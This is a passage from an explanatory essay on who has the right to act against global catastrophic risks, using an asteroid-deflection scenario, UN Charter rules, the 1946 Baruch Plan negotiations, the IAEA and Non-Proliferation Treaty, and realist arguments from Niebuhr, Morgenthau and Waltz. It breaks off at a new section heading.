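# Legitimacy and authority in international responses to global catastrophic risks

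## What legitimacy and authority mean in a global emergency

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would severely harm people worldwide, up to human extinction. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) includes any risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and some uses of artificial intelligence. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to these risks, or even to foresee them. Responses therefore come from states, which act alone, in coalitions or through international organisations. Governments and scholars have argued since 1946 about who has the right to act. One camp holds that a response is legitimate when states agreed to it through a fair procedure. The other holds that the states able to act must decide, because arrangements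 for sharing the decision fail when the danger is greatest.

An asteroid is a good first case because no government caused the threat. Suppose astronomers establish that an asteroid a kilometre across will strike the Earth in eight years. One state has a nuclear device and a rocket that could carry it to the asteroid, where a blast near the surface might push the asteroid off course. Other governments object. Some fear that the blast will break the asteroid and scatter the pieces, or that a weak push will only move the point of impact from one country to another. Others oppose any nuclear explosion in space. What would give the state with the rocket, or anyone else, the right to decide?

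Specialists have rehearsed a similar emergency. *Overview of the 2019 Planetary Defense Conference Asteroid Impact Exercise* (Chodas, 2019) describes a fictional asteroid due to hit Earth in exactly eight years. It was at most 260 metres across, enough to devastate a region but not the world. The participants chose six spacecraft to ram it and planned a nuclear device as a backup, then dropped the backup amid legal and political challenges. Three of the spacecraft reached the asteroid and deflected most of it, but a 60-metre fragment broke off and headed for New York. According to *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019), nobody had sent the nuclear device because of "widespread controversy that was not resolved in time". *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) recounts a 2017 exercise in which several fictional states did use a nuclear device, without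 the approval of the United Nations Security Council and without trying gentler methods first. The device worked, but Byers and Boley judge that its use was almost certainly illegal.

These stories are scripted, and the organisers picked a worst case for New York, so they don't show how often deadlock or acting alone would end badly. The warning time is realistic, though. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) records that in January 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Further observations then brought the figure down.

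### Power, legality, authority and legitimacy

The state with the rocket has the power to change what happens whether or not anyone agrees, but whether it may lawfully do so is a separate question. The lawyers who advise SMPAG (2021), a planning group of national space agencies, concluded that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion in space, even for planetary defence. But the treaty binds only its parties, which include the United States, Russia, Britain and India but not China, France or North Korea. Under treaty law alone, China could lawfully set off a nuclear explosion in space that would be illegal for the United States. Byers and Boley argue that a customary rule now closes most of this gap. Even if they are wrong, few people would conclude that staying out of a treaty gives China a better claim to decide for the world.

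Authority is the standing to give directives that others treat as a reason to comply, apart from any threats or rewards. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. A club member who has agreed to follow the rules, for example, has a reason to follow each of them, even those that seem pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes this practical authority from the theoretical authority of an expert, whose judgment is a reason to believe something. Astronomers have theoretical authority about the asteroid's orbit. Their calculations give governments a reason to believe that it is coming, but no duty to obey an astronomer who wants to launch a mission against it.

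*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane observe that when people disagree over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about who believes it does.

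An actor can have some of these without the others. A state that launches in secret, in breach of a treaty and using a bad estimate of the asteroid's mass, has only power. The Security Council could lawfully authorise a mission that no state is able to build. It could also lawfully approve a plan that protects the Council's leading members by moving the point of impact towards a poor country, but being lawful would do little to make that plan legitimate. Engineers in a breakaway coalition may treat their director's orders as binding while the rest of the world thinks the director has no right to give them. A popular leader who has faked the tracking data may enjoy worldwide trust without deserving it. An honest, fairly chosen panel may hold the right to decide even when the public has turned against it because of rumours.

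The state with the rocket needs only a liberty to launch it, meaning a justification for going ahead, preferably with a duty on others not to interfere. To order the evacuation of a foreign coast or the cancellation of a rival mission, it needs the power to impose duties on other states, which is much harder to justify. An argument that justifies the launch may therefore not give the state authority over anyone.

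According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Thomas Hobbes did not distinguish effective authority from legitimate authority. In his view, people can create a sovereign by agreement or by promising to obey a power that threatens them, and either sovereign is legitimate as long as it protects them. A century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau contrasted a legitimate order with one that merely expresses power. When the state with the rocket points to the protection it offers, its argument resembles Hobbes's, but Hobbes also required a promise of obedience, which the objecting governments have not made.

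Legitimacy also requires less than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that it should, because people disagree too much about justice to build support for any institution on it, and because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. A deflection plan could divide the costs and risks imperfectly and still deserve support.

### Where a right to decide could come from

State consent is the simplest standard of legitimacy. It holds that an international body is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by agreement under the recognised procedures of international law. Buchanan and Keohane reject this view because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens' rights, and it is hard to see how the consent of such governments could confer a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* adds that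 poor states bargain under pressure, since they usually lose more if negotiations fail, and that a consent rule lets a state stay out of a valuable arrangement for no good reason. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed that consent should count when it results from fair negotiation among representative states, and that others should respect a refusal only if it rests on reasonable disagreement. This test would protect a government that refuses because its own models show fragments falling on its cities, but not one holding out for a trade concession. However, somebody has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and the state with the rocket is badly placed to do so.

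Procedural legitimacy comes from how a decision was made, including who took part and what rule they followed. It extends further than consent because a fair procedure can give the losing side a reason to accept a result it voted against. A fair procedure does not guarantee that the decision will be right or made before the launch window closes.

Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. This account fits the use of expertise in the asteroid case very well, because every government already has reason to prevent the impact, and most would do worse with their own orbit calculations than with those of a specialist body. But it is a poor fit for deciding how to share the risk. In the 2019 exercise, the possible impact points ran from Hawaii across the United States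 to central Africa, and skill in astronomy cannot settle how much risk people at one end should bear for people at the other.

Performance legitimacy comes from the results an institution delivers. Functionalists, the theorists who favour it, justify international bodies by the coordination they secure, and value state consent mainly because it gives those bodies the recognition they need to function. (Buchanan and Keohane's own standard also requires that an institution be able to revise its goals in response to outside criticism.) A disease agency can build a record over many outbreaks, but a body responding to an asteroid has one attempt and must decide before there are any results to judge it by.

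That leaves necessity, the claim that there was no other way. Under international law, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the act was the sole means of protecting an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and only if it did not seriously impair an essential interest of other states or of the international community. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because the peril was not imminent and Hungary had time to find a lawful way out. A plea made with eight years of warning could be rejected on the same ground. Byers and Boley think it might succeed once no alternative to a nuclear device remained. But Barbee and colleagues point out that the push needed to turn an asteroid aside grows as the impact approaches, so waiting until the plea is stronger would make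 the mission harder. Even a successful plea would only excuse the breach; the state would still owe compensation for the damage and would gain no right to command.

### Unanimity, consensus, majority and weighted voting

"The world agreed" can describe a decision made under any of several rules. Unanimity requires every participant to vote yes. Consensus requires only that nobody formally objects, so silence counts as assent and a single objection blocks the decision. Under majority rule, each participant has one vote and the majority decides. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, as the International Monetary Fund does based on financial quotas. The table applies these rules to the 193 members of the United Nations, assuming that every state votes yes or no.

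| Rule | What a decision needs | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 193 votes in favour | 1 state |
| Consensus | No formal objection | 1 state, if it will object openly |
| Two-thirds majority | 129 votes in favour | 65 states |
| Simple majority | 97 votes in favour | 97 states |
| Weighted voting | A set share of the total weight | Depends on the weights |

Consensus seems less demanding than unanimity because no state has to vote in favor, so its legitimacy depends on whether silence counts as consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that it does only if everyone understands silence that way, the time and manner of objecting are clear, objecting is easy, and the consequences of dissent are not prohibitive. The last condition might not hold for a small state that depends on the launching power for aid. The law sets a stricter standard for consent than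 diplomatic practice does. SMPAG's lawyers concluded that a state gives up its legal complaint about a nuclear deflection by supporting it, but not by merely staying silent.

### The Charter rules on force and the veto

The United Nations Charter sets the legal minimum. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Under Chapter VII the Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists, impose measures such as embargoes, and take military action if it considers those measures inadequate. All members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and their duties under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties.

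An asteroid is not a state, so a strike on it does not breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and the launching state has no need to plead self-defence. The Security Council could declare the asteroid a threat to the peace and authorise the nuclear device, which would override the test ban. Byers and Boley have no doubt that the Council has this power, and they note that it invoked Chapter VII after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. The General Assembly can only make recommendations. Each member has one vote, and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly's support could show wide consent to a mission, but it could not lift the treaty ban.

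An objecting government might consider destroying the rocket on its pad, which would be a use of force against another state. Such force is pre-emptive if it is used against an imminent attack and preventive if it is used against a danger that may arise later. Bombing the factory years before the launch would be preventive. Bombing the fuelled rocket might count as pre-emptive, if sending an asteroid towards another country counts as an attack at all. Neither kind of force fits easily with the words of Article 51, and preventive force fits them less well. States disagree sharply about pre-emptive self-defence, with the United States pressing for a broad right and many smaller states resisting it.

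A substantive Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each permanent member therefore has a veto, though in practice an abstention does not block a resolution. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. If the state with the rocket is a permanent member, it can veto any order to stop; otherwise, any one permanent member can deny it approval. Most writers on planetary defence treat the veto as an obstacle, but Byers and Boley add that it could also guard against a hasty mission based on poor science.

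### Three questions in dispute

Whether procedure confers a legitimacy that power cannot is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one. If approval by a recognised body makes other states more willing to help, pay or not interfere, then procedure provides something that having the rocket does not.

The record of arms control, disease control and inspection provides some evidence on whether cooperative prevention works better than acting alone. The comparison is difficult because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, it is hard to know whose actions, if anyone's, prevented it.

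Realists object to shared authority, in which states give an international body some power to decide, inspect or enforce. Realism is a family of theories holding that states, with no ruler above them, must rely on their own power for security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple version in which states care more about their advantage over one another than about shared gains, so their cooperation stays shallow and fragile. If that holds for every danger, a threatened country would be foolish to wait for an international body to decide. If it holds mainly where one state gains from another's restraint, as with weapons, shared authority could fail there and still work against an asteroid.

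## 1945 to 1970: international control of atomic energy

Authority over weapons is the hardest kind for governments to share. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to remove atomic bombs from national arsenals and protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada.

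Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was their leading physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their plan.

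### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection. This was difficult because civilian atomic programmes and bomb programmes share most of their steps. Both mine and refine uranium, and both then need either a plant that separates out the rare isotope uranium-235 or a reactor that turns uranium into plutonium. If states could own these facilities and only had to promise not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended to do with material they held legally.

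Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against theft at a single separation plant under national control. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. Few good scientists would want the job, which the consultants compared to enforcing Prohibition. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank, keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. A government that feared its rival was cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. All five consultants agreed that a ban policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

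They still thought the problem manageable because atomic energy depended on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process, and rich ores of both metals occur in few places.

### What the authority would own, and how it would give warning

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that made bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. Governments and companies could do all other atomic work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and science, running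 small research reactors, and eventually operating power stations on fuel leased from the authority. About half of the world's atomic power would come from the authority's own plants and half from licensed ones.

This arrangement removed the need to guess at intentions. Any uranium mine not run by the authority would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so opening one would serve as a warning. If the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask the Court to request access.

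The authority's own plants were the obvious target for a government that wanted bombs quickly. Barnard and colleagues did not think the authority could defend them, and expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had an advantage. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its purpose well before it had a bomb, and other governments could take over the plants on their own soil and arm themselves. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, later estimated that getting from seizure to a bomb would take about twelve months, or much less if the government had prepared in secret. The scheme therefore left much to national power. The authority would provide warning, but states would have to supply the force to act on it, "alone or in concert" as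 Barnard and colleagues put it.

One of the plan's technical assumptions was weak. The consultants believed that mixing certain substances into plutonium or uranium-235 would "denature" it, making it useless for bombs unless someone built a complex plant to purify it. Licensed power stations would run on this denatured fuel. The claim caused confusion, so the government convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to clarify it (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Baruch told the Commission that the public had overrated the method. The doubts about plutonium proved justified in 1962, when the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of the kind that power reactors produce.

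The consultants left the timetable to negotiation. They argued that the order in which the United States made its concessions would determine whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. Acheson's committee added in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. It estimated that the first disclosures of secret information might shorten the five years a well-equipped rival would need to build a bomb by as much as a year.

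### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's answer

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the central idea of an authority that would do the dangerous work, though he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had wanted ownership or leases. His main addition was punishment. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. He told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to block the penalties.

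Baruch also stated openly when the United States would disarm. Once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, bomb production would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. Acheson's committee had left the date for Americans to decide later, but Baruch made it a condition that other governments had to accept.

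TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the speech had a warm reception in the hall, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". One reason, which TIME gave later, was that a government immoral enough to commit a serious violation would probably also refuse its punishment, whatever it had signed. If the violator was a great power, punishing it meant war, with or without a veto. Abolishing the veto would have changed who could lawfully start that war without making it easier to win.

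Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. As he summarised it two years later in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), every party would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months, it would pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko held that sovereignty required each state to punish offenders within its borders, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Since only the United States had any bombs to destroy, it would have given up a great deal immediately and the Soviet Union almost nothing. A Dutch delegate answered by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

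The two positions moved a little closer. Soviet leaders accepted international inspection in late 1946, and in June 1947 they proposed a commission that would visit declared plants periodically and could investigate suspected violations. The Americans replied that visits to declared plants could not find undeclared ones. Gromyko reasonably answered the general complaint that states might break a simple ban by pointing out that the same is true of every treaty, and governments sign treaties anyway. But the American case rested on the fear that the harm from a hidden bomb, unlike the harm from a broken tariff agreement, could not be repaired afterwards.

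### The votes

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported on 30 December that ten members of the Commission had voted for a report containing the main American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Commission's report included the ban on vetoes over punishment. It also noted that a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence under the Charter, which would have let them act without waiting for the Council.

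The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Council sent the matter back for more work in March 1947. On 22 June 1948 nine of its eleven members voted to approve the plan that the Commission's majority had since developed, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, and Ukraine also voted against it. The General Assembly approved the same plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. That was far more than the required two-thirds, but it did not bind the Soviet Union, which had voted against the plan and was the only state then close to building its first bomb.

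### Why the plan failed

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet scientists tested their first device in August 1949. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, settled the wording of Soviet proposals. Their close attention to the wording is poor evidence that they wanted an agreement. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the country looked as if it opposed verification altogether. A few weeks later Molotov asked Stalin's permission to add international control to the Soviet proposal, explaining that the Americans were attacking its absence. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.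 This is a late recollection of another man's thinking, though Gromyko was as well placed as anyone to judge.

If Gromyko was right, no American offer would have succeeded. But the terms offered would have been hard for any Soviet government to accept. The authority would first survey and take control of uranium deposits, which meant sending foreign geologists into a country that relied heavily on secrecy. The United States would keep its bombs and the plants that made them until later. Barnard and colleagues assured readers that if the plan collapsed at any stage, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet officials could take this to mean that their country would bear the risk. Gromyko complained in 1948 that Baruch had offered a detailed programme for raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel.

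American officials had their own reason to keep the bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that their army was demobilising fast while large Soviet forces stayed in Europe. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) faulted the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and not considering Soviet needs enough.

Each side wanted the other to go first. If the Americans destroyed their bombs within three months, they would have nothing to bargain with if the Soviet Union then obstructed inspection, but if the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the Americans could find a reason to keep their bombs. Theorists now call this a commitment problem, in which a deal might benefit both sides but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once its position improves. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting*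 (1947), Colombia's delegate, Zuleta Ángel, said he could not see how anyone could fairly ask the Americans to destroy their weapons before an effective system existed.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about more than the order of steps. In the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), the American delegate said that nuclear fuel would leave American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment. By January 1952 the Soviet Union was proposing that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. The two governments still could not agree, because the Soviet proposal barred the control body from interfering in a state's domestic affairs, while the majority plan required an international body to own and run part of every state's industry.

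The question of who would control that body bears most directly on legitimacy. In March 1947 Gromyko predicted that the authority would have a majority that "may make one-sided decisions" and on whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He later described the plan as an international trust run by American financial and industrial monopolies. His language was propaganda, but he was right about the majority. Twenty of the fifty-one founding members of the United Nations were Latin American states, most of them close to the United States, and western Europe and the British dominions supplied many more votes. The Soviet Union could count on about six. Under majority rule it would lose nearly every contested decision about mines and factories on its own soil.

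However, the majority did not always follow the United States. TIME reported that in December 1946 most of the Commission's members opposed Baruch's demand for an immediate vote. His inflexibility privately annoyed Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and only Australia and Brazil supported him. He had to accept a Canadian amendment that sent the report back for redrafting. Soviet leaders were also willing to be outvoted on some matters. Kihss quoted Gromyko's statement that inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". But Gromyko would not accept a hostile majority with the power to punish the Soviet Union or manage its economy.

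Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably enough to explain why no agreement followed. The dispute about the majority would have remained even under a more flexible Soviet leader. A vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result only if they accept being bound by that group of voters. The Soviet Union did not, at least where its survival was at stake. The ten votes for the plan in December 1946 therefore gave it a good claim to procedural legitimacy among the countries that cast them, but very little in Moscow.

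### World government, threats of war and the realists

Some people thought the plan was too timid. Albert Einstein argued in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and entrust the secret of the bomb to it. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, published earlier that year, had traced war to the existence of separate sovereign states and sold very widely. Supporters of world government argued that treaties between sovereign states always break down, and that only a government with laws binding on individuals could keep the peace. In November 1947 four leading Soviet scientists replied in an open letter to Einstein that "world government" was a respectable name for the domination of the world by capitalist monopolies. Gromyko had made the same complaint about the Atomic Development Authority, a much smaller body.

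Others considered using the American monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and signed Acheson's covering letter, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the bomb-making capacity of any country that was not a firm ally before that country could become a threat. Such preventive force would have required no treaty or vote, and the United States alone would have decided which countries could be trusted.

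The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed using the threat of war to bring about world government. In October 1945, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join, and suggested that a pretext for war would be easy to find if it refused. A year later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued for pressing the Soviet Union to accept international government even at the risk of war, and thought it almost certain that Soviet leaders would give way. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a Western alliance should offer the Soviet Union membership and go to war if it declined. In November 1948 he gave a talk at Westminster School that newspapers reported as a call to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but he disputed that account. He gave up the idea of threatening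 war after the Soviet test of 1949, denied for some years that he had held it, and admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

Russell generally argued for threatening war and hoped that fighting one would be unnecessary. The threat was less credible than he supposed, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and a Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. It was also unclear what authority a government created in this way could claim. Hobbes would have accepted a promise made out of fear, but most later theorists of legitimacy would not, and a conquered Soviet Union would have needed policing for a very long time. American policymakers rejected preventive war in a secret strategy review in April 1950, partly because they doubted it would succeed and partly because they thought the public would find it repugnant. That August, Secretary of the Navy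 Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him.

The realists of the 1940s rejected world government without accepting preventive war. *The Illusion of World Government*, by the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949 and argued that advocates of world government had mistaken the need for a world order for proof that one was possible. Niebuhr argued that governments cannot create communities because they depend on existing ones, held together by shared customs, loyalties and a rough agreement about justice. A police force can deal with a few lawbreakers but cannot hold together a society split in two. The founding of the United States is the usual counterexample, but Niebuhr answered that the founders already had a common language and had fought a common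 war before they wrote a constitution. He did not think fear of the bomb could replace such ties. He observed that people had often united against a common enemy, but that peoples had never formed a community because they feared each other.

Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reached a similar view in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He agreed with the world federalists that lasting peace would require a world state. But such a state would need people willing to obey it, fight for it and put it ahead of their own nation when the two conflicted, and in 1948 very few were. He thought patient diplomacy between the great powers had to come first, because it could settle particular quarrels and might slowly build the community that a world state would need. The Soviet objection to a hostile majority is what one would expect if he was right. Citizens outvoted at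 home usually obey because they expect to win other votes and trust the winners not to ruin them, and Soviet leaders had no such expectation or trust.

One weakness of the argument is that shared institutions sometimes help to create the trust they need. In 1952, seven years after the end of a war between them, France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Like the atomic plan, this was meant to take materials for war out of purely national control. Niebuhr could have replied that the six had a common enemy to the east and an American army to protect them. The example is still evidence against a strict rule that community must come first, though it gives little reason to think that the United States and the Soviet Union could have done the same in 1946. Later realists put less weight on community and more on the fact that states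 have no ruler above them.

### The agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments eventually agreed on a system close to the one that Lilienthal's consultants had called hopeless. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in July 1957. It did not own the world's uranium or run its nuclear plants. Its statute allowed it to apply safeguards to projects it assisted, and to other activities when the states concerned requested it. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. If its Board of Governors found a violation, it could cut off assistance and report the matter to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

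Safeguards on particular projects did not stop a state from building a bomb elsewhere. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Ireland had campaigned since 1958 for a treaty against the further spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union now wanted to stop the spread too. Soviet leaders were especially anxious to keep the bomb from West Germany, and American leaders did not want allies who could start a nuclear war on their own. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

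The resulting Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept the Agency's safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. States with nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone or help others make them. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to share equipment and knowledge for it as fully as possible. They also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

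These terms are openly unequal. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those five need not accept safeguards, and their promise to negotiate has no deadline. The other members' promise took effect immediately and is subject to inspection. Any amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state that has joined. Zuleta Ángel had foreseen part of this in 1947, when he warned that if a permanent member could block punishment for itself or a friendly state, the system would work only against the countries least likely to build a bomb.

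Nearly every country has nonetheless joined the treaty, which the General Assembly commended in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. A state with no plans for a bomb gave up little by joining and gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building one. Inspection by an international agency made that assurance more reliable than a neighbour's promise. Many governments also wanted reactors and expected membership to help them get the technology. Allies of the United States could rely on American protection and also came under American pressure to join. West Germany and Japan signed within two years of the treaty's opening for signature but did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976 respectively.

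Smaller states also won changes. Mexico and others pressed for the clause on disarmament negotiations. Several governments resisted a permanent treaty, so the final text ran for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. A party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This exit weakened the treaty as a barrier to proliferation but made it much easier to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required most states to give up a weapon they did not have and let each decide whether to stay, whereas Baruch had asked states to put mines and factories under a body they could not control and to accept punishment they could not block.

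Two governments drafted the treaty and the others amended the drafts, so the bargaining was unequal, though less unfair than the result might suggest. Some of the states that mattered most also withheld their consent. France abstained in 1968, and China, whose seat at the United Nations the government in Taiwan still held, denounced the treaty, though both joined in 1992. India abstained and refused to sign, objecting that only the countries without bombs were giving anything up. Its test of a nuclear device in 1974 did not breach the treaty, because it had never consented to it.

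## 1979 to 1995: the realist case against shared authority

Niebuhr and Morgenthau had argued that a world authority would fail because there was no world community to support it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz reached a similar conclusion from the structure of the international system alone, in a theory now called structural realism. Unlike citizens, states have no government above them that can protect and punish them. Waltz called this condition anarchy and argued that it forces each state to look after itself, even in peacetime. By this argument, a peaceful government would also arm if it couldn't be sure of its neighbours.

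### No enforcer above the great powers

Waltz saw a dilemma in any plan for a central agency. States would entrust their safety to it only if it could protect them from one another, so it would have to be stronger than the strongest of them. But the stronger it was, the more each state would lose if a rival controlled it, and the harder they would all fight to control it. Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war. Gromyko's fear of a hostile majority running Soviet mines fits this argument well. The American consultants of 1946 had avoided the dilemma by giving their authority almost no forces, which left enforcement to the states.

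The objection applies mainly to great powers. An international body with no army can act against a weak state if strong states lend it their forces. Enforcement against a great power would mean a major war, as it would have with Baruch's penalties.

Waltz considered common dangers, including pollution and the spread of nuclear weapons, and accepted that no state could deal with them alone. But he denied that the need for action produces anyone able to act. He thought only very capable states could do the work, and he expected them to do more when there were few of them, because a state with a large share of the world's power has a large stake in how the world is run. This supports the view that the states able to act will decide, but it doesn't show that they have a right to decide.

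The political theorist Daniel Deudney accepted that states seek security but drew a different conclusion. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argued that states' ability to live safely without a common authority depends on how much harm they can do to one another, and how quickly. When armies marched on foot, distance gave a state some protection and time to recover from defeat, but nuclear missiles took away both. A state that relies on its own weapons is now exposed to every nuclear power's misjudgements, so even a government that cares only about its own security has reason to accept limits on itself in return for limits on others. Deudney did not want a world state, because a body holding all the weapons would also be a danger. His model was the United States before 1861, whose member states bound themselves to a union with a small army of its own.

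The historian Campbell Craig found a similar argument among the realists. *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) traces how hydrogen bombs led Morgenthau, by the early 1960s, to see a world state as an urgent need as well as a distant ideal. Craig thought Waltz avoided the same conclusion only by trusting deterrence. Waltz had argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because leaders who expect retaliation are careful.

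Much therefore depends on how long deterrence can last. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, the chance of failure within a century would be about 10%. At one in a hundred, it would be 63%. Nobody knows the actual figure. Deudney and Craig identify a strong motive for states to bind themselves, but they don't resolve Waltz's dilemma about who would control the enforcer. Deudney's model lasted about seventy years before it ended in a civil war.

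### Cheating and unequal gains

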